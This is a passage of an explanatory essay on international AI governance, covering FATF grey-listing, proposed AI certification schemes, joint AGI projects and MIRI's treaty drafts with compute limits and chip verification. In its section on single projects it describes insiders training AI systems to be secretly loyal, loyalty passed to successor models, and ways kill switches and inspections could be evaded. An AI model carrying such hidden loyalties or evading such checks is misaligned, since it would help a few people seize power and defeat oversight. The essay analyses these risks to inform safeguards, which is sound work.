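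Morse gave the main results in a 2023 talk at the UCLA Burkle Center. After 60 months, almost all the listed countries had a strong law, compared with about 25% of the unlisted ones. Listed countries were eight times as likely to adopt one. These figures are reasonably consistent. If 25% of unlisted countries pass a law within five years, and listed countries are eight times as likely to pass one in any given month, about 90% of listed countries should pass one within five years.

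Selection is a smaller worry here than with the nuclear treaty, which mostly willing countries joined. FATF lists countries with weak rules, so they start behind. In 2009, about 20% of the countries that were never listed already had strong laws, while none of the countries listed later had them. The listed countries then overtook the unlisted ones, including Germany and Brazil. But FATF also tells a listed country which laws it must pass to get off the list, so some of the effect may come from clear instructions and close attention. Morse found that the countries most dependent on cross-border banking complied fastest, which is evidence that money matters. In the Philippines, companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad lobbied for the new rules.

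Whether listing costs a country money is less certain. Morse also found that it reduced cross-border bank lending. Case-Ruchala and Nance reran that analysis and found that gaps in the data had cut the number of listed countries from 47 to ten. When they put all 47 back, the effect disappeared. This required them to drop the controls for other economic factors, but doing so had made little difference among the original ten. They found no effect on foreign purchases of shares and bonds either. But *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) found that grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer cross-border payments. Both results can be right, because a country may lose payments without losing investment.

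The lists may therefore work partly because governments overestimate the harm of being listed. That could be enough to get a finance ministry to pass a law that requires little sacrifice, but it is unlikely to make a government give up something valuable, because a government facing that choice will work out how much harm listing would actually do.

### Good laws, careless banks

Passing a law is also easier than enforcing it. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Launderings Costs*, reports that 96% of countries comply or largely comply with FATF's demand to make money laundering a crime. Yet leaked files showed that HSBC's Swiss bankers had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities, and the Panama Papers revealed that banks and law firms routinely broke the rules. Much of that conduct predates the current lists, but recent experiments found that banks still often failed to screen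 customers properly, and that wealthy countries were among the worst.

FATF now grades results as well as laws, which helps. But nobody knows how much money criminals launder, so the graders can't easily tell whether a country has reduced laundering. Aviation regulators can count crashes, but AI auditors would have the same difficulty as FATF's graders, because a country whose AI companies have caused no disaster may have a good regulator or may have been lucky.

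The costs fall mostly on poor countries. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* counts 87 countries that have been on the lists at some point. After the June 2025 additions, the only listed countries from the richer part of the world were Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands. Morse described Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks and now have one, which can charge more. For a time, no bank would serve Vanuatu or Nauru. FATF's rules are only part of the reason, since banks also faced new capital rules after the 2008 financial crisis. Morse's *International Institutions and Spillover Effects* (2020) finds that the rules large economies imposed after that crisis unintentionally made it harder for weaker economies to finance trade.

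An AI body could do similar damage if it failed countries that are merely too poor to run a competent regulator. ICAO sets a better example. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train the staff.

### An AI organisation that certifies countries

Trager and colleagues, who include researchers at Oxford and employees of Microsoft, propose an International AI Organization that would certify governments in much the same way. To pass, a government would have to license models trained with more than a set amount of computing, the companies that train them, and large data centres. They suggest thresholds of 10^24 operations for a model and 1,000 advanced chips for a data centre, and say the model threshold would need regular adjustment. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. Auditors would check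 that the law existed and that the regulator could enforce it.

Certified countries would refuse to import products that use AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. The European Union can already bar models from its market. The weaker version of the plan lets each country decide whether to impose these restrictions, while the stronger version certifies only countries that write them into law. Enforcement usually fails because everyone waits for someone else to take on the burden, but under the stronger version governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) adds that the scheme needs no treaty, so a few countries could start it.

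The proposal also addresses the fear that inspectors will pass secrets to a rival. American regulators would examine American companies, Chinese regulators would examine Chinese ones, and the international auditors would examine the regulators. Small countries could ask the organisation to monitor their companies for them.

### What would happen to a country that failed

Norvia, a hypothetical country, has one ambitious AI company, a large car industry and no chip factories. It has copied the model licensing law, but its regulator has six employees and has never checked a training run. The AI company likes this arrangement, as does the government, which hopes for jobs, and the carmakers have not yet taken a position.

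The auditors find out, and Norvia loses its certificate after a grace period. Its cars contain AI trained at home, so foreign buyers can no longer import them. Norvia's carmakers now want a real regulator, just as Mexico's airlines did. Importers abroad would still like cheap Norvian cars, and their governments may be tempted to ignore the ban, but under the stronger version those governments would risk losing their own certificates. Rival carmakers abroad welcome the ban. Their support helps enforcement, but it also gives their governments a reason to push for decertifying an honest competitor.

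Then the chip suppliers stop selling to Norvia. The suppliers lose a customer and will ask for exemptions, so the certified countries must agree that none of them will allow a sale that another has refused. The AI company had the most to gain from a weak regulator, but it can't train its next model without chips, so it may ask for the inspections it used to avoid.

A hypothetical example shows how large the group of certified countries has to be. Suppose Norvia expects to gain $40 billion over ten years from lax rules, and $200 billion over the same period from exports that contain AI. Auditors have an 80% chance of catching Norvia, and if they do, it loses its sales of those exports to certified countries. If those countries buy a share *m* of the exports, Norvia's expected loss is 0.8 × $200 billion × *m*, or $160*m* billion. It should comply once *m* is above 25%. Each new member makes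 the threat stronger, as with the trade limits in the chemical weapons treaty.

The import ban is the weaker half of the plan. Anyone can see a foreign aircraft on a runway, but a customs officer can't tell by looking at a car which AI model helped design its brakes. Software is also much harder to stop than chips because it crosses borders without passing through customs, and Trager and colleagues accept that governments would need better ways to control it.

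### Would it work on superintelligence?

Suppose that lax rules also give Norvia a 10% chance of building superintelligence first. Even if every customer is in a certified country, Norvia can expect to lose at most $160 billion. Lax rules already bring in $40 billion, so it will cheat if it values superintelligence at more than $1.2 trillion, which is less than Spain produces in a year. A government that expects superintelligence to bring military dominance would value it far more highly.

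Cutting off chips does more, because it makes success less likely. If getting caught lowers Norvia's chance of success from 10% to 1%, its overall chance is 2.8%, and it can expect to gain from cheating only if the prize is worth more than about $4.3 trillion. The cutoff helps only if suppliers act before Norvia has all the chips it needs. The FAA took more than two years to restore Mexico's rating, and AI audits that slow would come too late.

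An import ban also has no effect on a model that nobody sells. A developer could keep its best system inside the company and use it to design the next one. And the proposal covers only civilian AI, so a government could move its superintelligence project into the defence ministry and keep its certificate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that exemptions for defence and national security recur in the laws it examines, and that governments often don't publish the rules that apply instead.

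The hardest cases are the United States and China. Norvia gives in because other countries control what it needs, but American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and China has a huge domestic market and is building its own chip industry. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips and a Dutch company makes the machines that print them, so in theory they could refuse to supply an uncertified United States. But Taiwan and the Netherlands both depend on American military protection.

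FATF's treatment of powerful countries suggests that a similar body for superintelligence might not shut them out if they failed. In 2016 FATF's reviewers gave the United States the lowest possible grade for its rules on identifying who really owns a company, yet FATF did not put the country on its grey list. In 2021 Congress passed a law to fix the problem, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist the country, despite Ukraine's request.

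Trager and colleagues recognise that the great powers agree less about AI than about aviation or the spread of nuclear weapons. They also warn that if an important market left the stronger version of the scheme, others might follow until little of it remained.

Certification would be more useful once the United States and China had agreed on rules for themselves. It could then spread those rules to other countries and stop developers from moving to wherever regulation was weakest. But the United States and China would each have to trust the other's regulators to supervise the leading laboratories there, because the arrangement that protects both countries' secrets also prevents either from checking for itself.

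## A shared laboratory: CERN, Intelsat and plans for a single project

Certification would leave American and Chinese developers racing each other, each under its own government. A more drastic remedy is for governments to jointly run a single project to build the most powerful AI, and to forbid everyone else from trying. In the worked example, a project without rivals does better by being careful, even if nobody can punish it for being careless. The American consultants of 1946 had much the same idea for atomic energy.

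People who propose a shared AI project usually cite as a precedent either CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, or Intelsat, which ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Governments joined both willingly, but for different reasons.

### Why countries joined CERN

Twelve European governments founded CERN in 1954, when physicists were leaving for the United States and no European country could afford the biggest machines alone. About 25 countries belong today. Each pays in proportion to its national income, so Germany provides about a fifth of the money and Bulgaria well under 1%. But each has one vote on the governing council, which decides most matters by simple majority. The founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results.

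Members give up very little under these terms. They can still build their own accelerators, and so can non-members. The United States, which isn't a member, began building one larger than CERN's in Texas, but Congress cancelled it in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. Spain left CERN in 1969 and rejoined in 1983, and its absence gave other countries no reason to fear what its physicists might build.

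A laboratory meant to end the AI race would need nearly the opposite terms. It would have to keep its results secret, its work would have great military value, and its members would have to close or hand over their own projects. CERN is good evidence that countries will pool money for research none of them can afford alone, but hardly any evidence that they will give up a technology they could build themselves.

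### Why the United States shared its satellites

In the early 1960s the United States could have built a satellite network by itself. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the Oxford research group Forethought, explains why it didn't. The American government wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and feared that AT&T, which carried nearly all American international calls, would build a network serving only rich countries. The government also needed other countries to build ground stations or allow them on their territory. European governments considered a rival system, realised they lacked the technology, and bargained for the best terms they could get.

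Under the interim agreements of 1964, each member's votes depended on its use of long-distance telephone lines. This gave the United States 60.1%, with a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% from other members, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, the 12.5% dropped to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them. Most votes were unanimous. In exchange for their capital, members got satellite service, a financial return and free access to the inventions.

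Intelsat's network covered the world by 1969. The Europeans had won a promise to renegotiate, and the final agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40% and took management away from an American company.

Intelsat is the better model for attracting a leading country, because it let the leader keep most of the control. But the promise to renegotiate was easy to make and keep because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. Superintelligence might widen that lead, and Forethought accepts that the United States would then be less willing to trade later influence for early control. Unlike in 1964, America's allies have a hold over the supply of chips, but they would lose that advantage once the United States had enough chips or could make its own.

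### The plans for AI

Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, described an "Island" for AI research in the Financial Times in April 2023, two months before the British government chose him to lead its AI taskforce. Researchers could try to build what he called God-like AI in a highly secure facility with no internet connection, but trying anywhere else would be illegal. Companies could sell the resulting systems only after the researchers had proved them safe. Hogarth cited CERN as a precedent for taking the profit motive out of dangerous research.

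In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) developed a similar idea in more detail. Only their consortium would be allowed to use more than about 10^24 operations to train a model. Member governments would order cloud companies to block larger training runs and would check each other's enforcement. The consortium's scientists would first try to build models that were no more capable than existing ones but provably safe, and would build more capable ones only if they succeeded. They would undergo background checks and could be imprisoned for leaks. They would perhaps work in Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. Any country could join. The first products would be medical and scientific discoveries, which cost almost nothing to share.

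Hausenloy and colleagues offer no voting rule and set aside the question of whether governments would agree to the plan. *Taking control* (2023) develops the plan further, adding a worldwide cap on computing and giving the consortium the job of stopping illegal projects. About 290 of the chips in the earlier example could reach the original limit of 10^24 operations in a hundred days, so the ban would now cover many developers far from the frontier. Trager and colleagues chose the same number for their certification scheme, but they would require a developer above it to get a licence rather than stop.

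Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is much more specific about who would decide. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four matter to the chip supply. Taiwan matters even more, but the plan leaves it out of the founders so that China could join more easily later. The project would hire AI companies to do the work and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, which Forethought accepts because it wants the project to have a large enough lead to be able to stop and start.

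The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries that stopped training frontier models would receive another 10%, half of it divided equally among them and half by population. Based on rough population figures, India would get about 1% and Kenya less than a tenth of 1%. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes.

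The United States could make most decisions alone. But setting the AI's goals, releasing its weights or deploying it would require two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders, so four allies acting together could block the United States. The consent requirement may be the one that matters, because the United States could reach two-thirds of the votes alone if companies bought all the shares on sale and only shares held by countries counted as votes. It would then have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5%.

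| | Hogarth's Island | Hausenloy and colleagues | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Left open | Any country, ideally with the United States and China in the lead | Nine founders, and others that buy shares |
| Voting | Left open | Left open | By shares, with extra conditions for major decisions |
| What outsiders may build | Anything short of God-like AI | Narrow systems, and models below the computing limit | Anything short of frontier models |
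| Who benefits | Companies, once a system is proved safe | All members, on equitable terms | Shareholders, and countries that give up frontier training |

Countries that gave up frontier training without joining would also get cheap access to the project's AI and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that kept training would lose all AI-related trade with the group. This is similar to certification, except that a country would have to give up the most valuable work instead of regulating it.

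The United States has the leading companies, but it might still agree to a joint project in order to share the cost. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, enough to run CERN for more than 500 years. Allies could also put pressure on the United States by threatening to withhold chips or close their markets. Forethought admits that these threats look far-fetched today, but governments might make them if they feared losing all their power to whoever built AGI first.

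Demis Hassabis is the best-known supporter of a CERN for AI. Asked about a pause at Davos, he said his dream was for the world's best minds to take the final steps to AGI together, with philosophers, economists and social scientists helping to decide what it should be used for (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026, reprinted from Robert Wright's newsletter). He didn't say who the members would be or how they would vote. By April he was calling international coordination very hard in the current political climate, according to Fortune (2026). His July essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes a standards body started by the United States and doesn't mention a shared laboratory. In August, Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI's top table* (2026) reported that he was using his move away from running Google DeepMind day to day to press for independent oversight.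 He may still want the laboratory, but he is putting his effort into oversight that governments could set up sooner.

The phrase "CERN for AI" can also mean a milder plan that leaves others free to train their own models. Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* describes a laboratory led by the European Union, with one hub for researchers and up to five for computing. It would be open to friendly countries and to private money after screening, and it would train Europe's own models. This might give Europe a stronger voice in negotiations, but it would also add a competitor to the race. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage uses the phrase for the opposite arrangement, in which the frontier developers merge into one secure and transparent project.

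### The danger of having only one

A single project would put the most powerful technology in the world under one management, and someone might seize control of it. The host country is the most obvious candidate, and under the Forethought plan half of the data centres would be in the United States.

The threat could also come from inside the project. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), for Forethought, that people who want to seize power have always needed many others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse to help. If AI systems do those jobs, a few leaders can seize power without them. An insider could also train a system to be secretly loyal to him, and that system could pass the loyalty on to the successors it helps to build. With a single project, every army and ministry in the member countries might depend on the same compromised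 model, whereas several competing developers would at least produce systems with different loyalties.

A monopoly also removes the people best able to notice its mistakes. China could ground the 737 MAX before the United States did because it had its own regulator. If one AI project employed most of the experts and repeating its work were a crime, outsiders would struggle to show that it was wrong. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and they suggest that a network of fewer than ten laboratories could replace a single site. CERN similarly has separate teams running its two largest detectors, and each found its own evidence for the Higgs boson in 2012. Rival teams would catch technical errors, but they would be less useful against a bad decision by the council that employs them both.

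The worst possibility is that a bad regime never ends, which the economist Bryan Caplan examined in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008). He argued that the Soviet and Chinese systems loosened largely because Stalin and Mao died and their successors believed in the cause less fervently, but also because people could see richer and freer countries abroad. A totalitarian world government would have no such neighbours, and new technology might help it choose loyal successors or keep its leader alive. Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of such a government arising within the next thousand years and lasting at least another thousand.

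That number is only a guess, but the reasoning behind it applies well to AI. A superintelligence that served a regime wouldn't age, and it would keep supporting the regime unless somebody retrained it. Other countries would still exist under an AI monopoly, so it wouldn't be a world government, but they might have little independence left if they depended on the project for their defence and medicine.

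Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* gives a very uncertain best guess that merging the Western projects would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. But Forethought's 2026 plan tentatively favours an international project over an American one or regulated companies. Both views can be right only if America's partners could really restrain the United States.

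### The argument for accepting the danger

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for a strong global authority in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in ten million would use such a bomb, a world of eight billion people would contain 800 bombers, and police who stopped 99% of them would still miss eight.

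Bostrom hypothesizes that technology will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls its semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't watch people closely enough to prevent every devastating act, no authority can make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that some would do terrible things. He describes two remedies, very thorough policing and effective global government. To show how far policing might have to go, he imagines everyone wearing a device that records what they do. He doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true, and he accepts that such powers could lead to tyranny.

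Superintelligence would at first be easier to police than these imaginary bombs, because building it will probably take an enormous data centre. An authority could watch a few dozen companies and governments and leave everyone else alone. But as algorithms improve and less computing is needed, the authority would end up inspecting small businesses. Supporters of a single project can reply that the project would have used its own AI to find better defences by then. But as long as the danger lasted, everyone's safety would depend on whoever controlled the project.

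### Spreading power instead

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that disaster and a global authority are not the only options. In "My techno-optimism" (2023) he proposed speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as vaccines, air filters and software that is hard to hack. He called this "d/acc", where the *d* stands for defensive and decentralised, among other things. Buterin observes that easily defended places, such as mountainous Switzerland, have often been able to govern themselves, and he argues that if defence becomes easier everywhere, people will need a powerful protector less.

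This would help against many dangers, and most of these defences are worth having anyway. They are less convincing against superintelligence, which might find an attack that nobody had thought to prepare for. The defences must also be built first, and a race leaves little time for that.

Buterin partly accepted this in a second essay in January 2025. He suggested that, if milder measures weren't enough, large AI chips could require new permission every week from three international bodies. Withholding it could cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two, while people prepared. Each permission would apply to every chip or to none, so the bodies couldn't stop their rivals while letting their friends carry on. That is a much safer power to create than a monopoly on superintelligence, although someone who controlled the bodies could still blackmail others by threatening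 a shutdown.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also wants to slow AI development without creating a monopoly. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes its proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, make the laboratories more transparent, and spread power across more companies and countries. The proposal depends on enforcing the slowdown, because more competitors would normally make a race worse, as Armstrong and colleagues found with their model.

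### Would the safeguards work?

The Forethought plan relies heavily on dividing physical control. Leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If the technology allows it, engineers would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require at least six of the nine.

The encryption protects a stored model better than one in use, because computers normally have to unlock the weights to run it. American troops who seized a running data centre in Texas might find the model already unlocked, and would surely disconnect the foreign switches first. Countries could also misuse their switches. If each of nine countries has an independent 5% chance of doing so in a given year, there is a 37% chance that at least one will. The switches may still be worthwhile, because an unnecessary shutdown is far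 less harmful than a coup, but any founder could use its switch to extract concessions.

The draft treaty would also expire, and members would have to replace it within five years of building AGI, or in 2045 if that came first. This is a sensible precaution against making early decisions permanent, but the new terms would depend on who held power at the time. In 1969 the Europeans could bargain with the United States, whose technical lead was shrinking, but five years after AGI the allies might be asking for concessions from a country that no longer needed their chips, money or researchers.

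Other safeguards work through the project's internal rules. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes such rules for a project run by the American government, though many would suit an international one. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with the power to forbid a training run. Before each stage, such as training a new model or letting staff use it, the developers would have to present evidence that continuing was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. Any worried employee could halt a training run immediately, but longer halts would need approval from higher up. Separate teams would audit the safety work and estimate the chance of catastrophe.

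These rules would do a lot to prevent haste and honest mistakes, but less to stop a president who wanted to keep the technology for himself. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends preparing for a coup within the project, possibly with an emergency shutdown or military intervention, but the president commands the military. The suggested models for choosing the board are American nuclear regulators whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms, so the board would be only as independent as the president and Senate allowed. Hastings-Woodhouse says that the concentration of power is outside the paper's scope.

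Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose a more direct approach: building AI systems that refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, and letting outsiders check them for hidden loyalties. This is the most promising safeguard, because it could still work after the soldiers had changed sides. But engineers would have to make the refusal reliable in a system smarter than they are, and auditors would have to find loyalties that someone had deliberately hidden. The auditors would also need to understand frontier models without having worked on one, unless the project let its staff leave and speak freely.

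The safeguards reduce the danger, but most of them work best before the project succeeds. How much danger is tolerable depends on the alternative. In the worked example, a careful project has a 95% chance of a safe result and a race has a 70% chance. If a takeover is as bad as any other disaster, a single project is better than a race as long as it adds less than about a 26% chance of a takeover. But if licences and inspections could give several developers a 90% chance of a safe result, the single project would have to keep the added chance below about 5%, and nobody can promise that about an institution without precedent. The stakes might also be lower than this assumes. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) includes among the possible outcomes that AGI changes little at first and competitors soon catch up. A monopoly would then be less dangerous, but there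 would also be less reason to create one.

A single project would end the race only if governments could find and stop every other project. Governments able to do that could probably also enforce safety rules on several developers, and so get much of the benefit without a monopoly. The best remaining argument for a single project is that it would be freer to pause, since it would have no competitors to watch.

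Some critics think even a perfectly governed project would be a mistake. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California (MIRI, 2025) considers a centralised project under tight international controls, with all other development banned, and thinks that by far the most likely outcome is that everyone dies. If its researchers are right, the 95% in the worked example is far too optimistic, and removing rival projects would do little to reduce the danger. In that case, the useful part of the plan would be the ban on other development, which should also cover the project itself.

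## A treaty to halt development: the proposed International Superintelligence Agency

MIRI has drafted a ban of this kind twice, with different governments in charge each time. The first draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Two months after the book came out, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) dropped the agency and gave control to the United States and China. A conference paper with the same title (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) kept that arrangement.

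Most of the institutions described so far would have to decide what careful development looks like. The MIRI researchers avoid this question because they think nobody, including a regulator, knows how to make a superintelligent system share human values. They would stop all work that leads towards such a system until somebody does, possibly for decades, and they think governments should do this even if the chance of human extinction is only 10%.

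### Who would be in charge

Under Article III of the book's treaty, every member country has one vote in a conference that meets at least once a year and sets policy and the budget. A 15-member Executive Council approves inspections and supervises the staff. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats on it but no veto, and the conference elects the other ten members. Most decisions need a simple majority, so eight members could approve an inspection in the United States or China over that country's objection.

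In the later paper, the Executive Council starts with only the United States and China, which must agree on every decision. A staff called the Coalition Technical Body does the daily work, and either country can veto its decisions. Other governments can join the agreement, and the council may give some of them seats.

| | The book's treaty | The later paper |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | 15 members | The United States and China, perhaps others later |
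| How it decides | Mostly by majority | By consensus |
| Challenge inspections | Need a majority of the council | Need the consent of both countries |
| Medium-sized training runs | May start after 30 days unless the agency asks for more time or refuses | Need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Amendments | Any member can block them | The council decides |
| Budget | All members pay | Council members pay |

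The United States and China are much more likely to sign the second version, since neither would want other countries to outvote it on a technology this important. But that version lets each of them veto a challenge inspection on its own territory. Even under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives no government such a veto, nobody has ever requested a challenge inspection. Scher and colleagues rely instead on American and Chinese intelligence agencies, which would receive everything the Technical Body learned. Satellites can find a suspicious building, but someone would still have to go inside to confirm what it is used for.

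Other countries would join partly because only members could own large clusters of AI chips or buy the machines that make them. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly restricts trade with non-members. Under the later paper's proposal, however, these countries would accept rules that two governments could change without them.

### What the limits would permit

Both drafts limit training compute because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

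| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | The developer reports its code and data, waits for approval and accepts monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The treaty would cap additional training of an existing model at a lower level, 10^23 operations. By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 operations each, and had released many of them for anyone to download. People could keep using these models but could not greatly improve them.

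To convert these numbers into chips and time, Scher and colleagues use Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip in 2025. An H100 that is busy half the time and uses fast, low-precision arithmetic completes about 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen of them would need about 63 million seconds, or two years, to reach the ban's threshold.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10^22 (monitoring) | Time to reach 10^24 (ban) |
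|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours |

A university laboratory with 16 of these chips could therefore train a model for a week without telling anyone, while a company with 1,000 would reach the training limit in under two weeks. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the best in the world in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, three times the limit.

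### Finding the chips

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared building that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips to a shared site, but they would still own them and could use them over the internet.

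Large sites are hard to hide because they use so much power. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but that finding groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Under their timetable, inspectors would monitor every site with more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those with more than 1,000 by day 10, those with more than 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. Yet the text of their agreement gives countries only 120 days to gather all the chips it covers. Two years seems more realistic, and negotiators would have to decide what to do about the missing chips in the meantime.

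New chips are easier to follow. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to print them. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory. Both drafts would require any factory that inspectors could not monitor to stop making AI chips.

But enough chips are already in circulation to break the ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Anyone who gathered 100,000 of them in one place and ran them for a hundred days could do more than 800 times the permitted amount of training.

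### Checking what the chips are doing

A declared data centre could still run existing models, so inspectors would have to tell whether it was running a model or training one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways to do this and estimates how soon each could be ready.

| Method | Estimated time until ready |
|---|---|
| A register of chips and their owners | Under 1 year |
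| Inspectors who count chips and check their identity | Under 1 year |
| Satellite photographs of data centres and chip factories | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre | Under 2 years |
| Chips that report their own location | 2–4 years |
| Seals and packaging that show whether anyone has tampered with a chip | 1–5 years |
| A secure processor attached to each chip to monitor or restrict its work | 2–3 years, including production |

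The quickest methods mainly show where the chips are. To learn what the chips have been used for, inspectors could ask the operator for a log and repeat a sample of the work in another data centre. Both sides would have to trust that data centre completely, because the sample could include some of the developer's most valuable code.

A simpler method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Training a large model requires the chips to exchange far more data than answering questions in text does. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could limit the connections with small changes to existing equipment and without seeing anyone's code. The limits might also prevent some permitted uses, such as generating video.

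Inspectors would face a problem similar to the one at a plutonium plant, where a small percentage error can conceal enough material for a bomb. At the speeds above, a banned training run takes about 280,000 chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour). A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors must account for more than 96% of them to rule out a violation that month. With 100,000 chips, they must account for more than 99.6%. A violator could also spread the work over a year, which would require inspectors to be even more accurate.

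Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could probably verify an agreement even if they needed one very soon, but only if they accepted intrusive inspections. Most methods for making inspections less intrusive need years of development. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on the security features that chips would need. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, adds that researchers have not examined many practical questions in detail. An agency that opened tomorrow would depend on people and cameras, and under both drafts it would have to order operators to switch off any chips it could not check.

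Two trends would make the agency's work harder. Developers are getting better at distributed training, which spreads one job across several sites, so sites that look harmless individually might together break the limit. Better algorithms also keep weakening any fixed limit. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, a permitted run of 10^24 operations would achieve what now takes 2.7 × 10^25. As of 2025, developers had used more than 10^25 operations on only about 30 models, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the paper.

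### Banning research as well

For this reason, both drafts restrict research on better training methods, ways to spread training across many sites, and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. Officials would classify each restricted topic as either controlled, meaning governments monitor the research, or prohibited, meaning nobody may fund, publish or teach it.

The book's treaty restricts research into every kind of AI beyond machine learning, the method behind today's models. The later paper restricts only work that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make the agreement harder to verify, and it explicitly permits applications such as drug discovery. Even the narrower rule would leave many researchers unsure whether their work was allowed, because finding out why a model makes mistakes may also show how to build a better one.

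Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a limit on chips alone would fail and that progress can come in jumps. For example, the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of progress. They also point out that governments already restrict some science. Since 1946, American law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. When a magazine tried to explain the hydrogen bomb in 1979, the government sued to stop it and then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech.

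Inspectors would interview AI researchers and track where they work, and the book's treaty would also let them monitor the researchers' whereabouts. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to track, but about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. Governments could also pay experts to do other work, as a programme founded in 1994 did with Soviet weapons scientists. These measures would probably slow the large, well-funded laboratories considerably, but Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with an original idea and ordinary computers would be much harder to notice.

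AI models that can do research are a newer problem. Both drafts let people keep running existing models, and Scher and colleagues judged that, as of August 2025, this did not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. But the "Pacing the Frontier" petition suggests this may soon change. If existing models can do AI research, a data centre could use them to break the research ban without training anything. Inspectors would then need to know what people were asking their models to do, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

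### Breakout and the response to it

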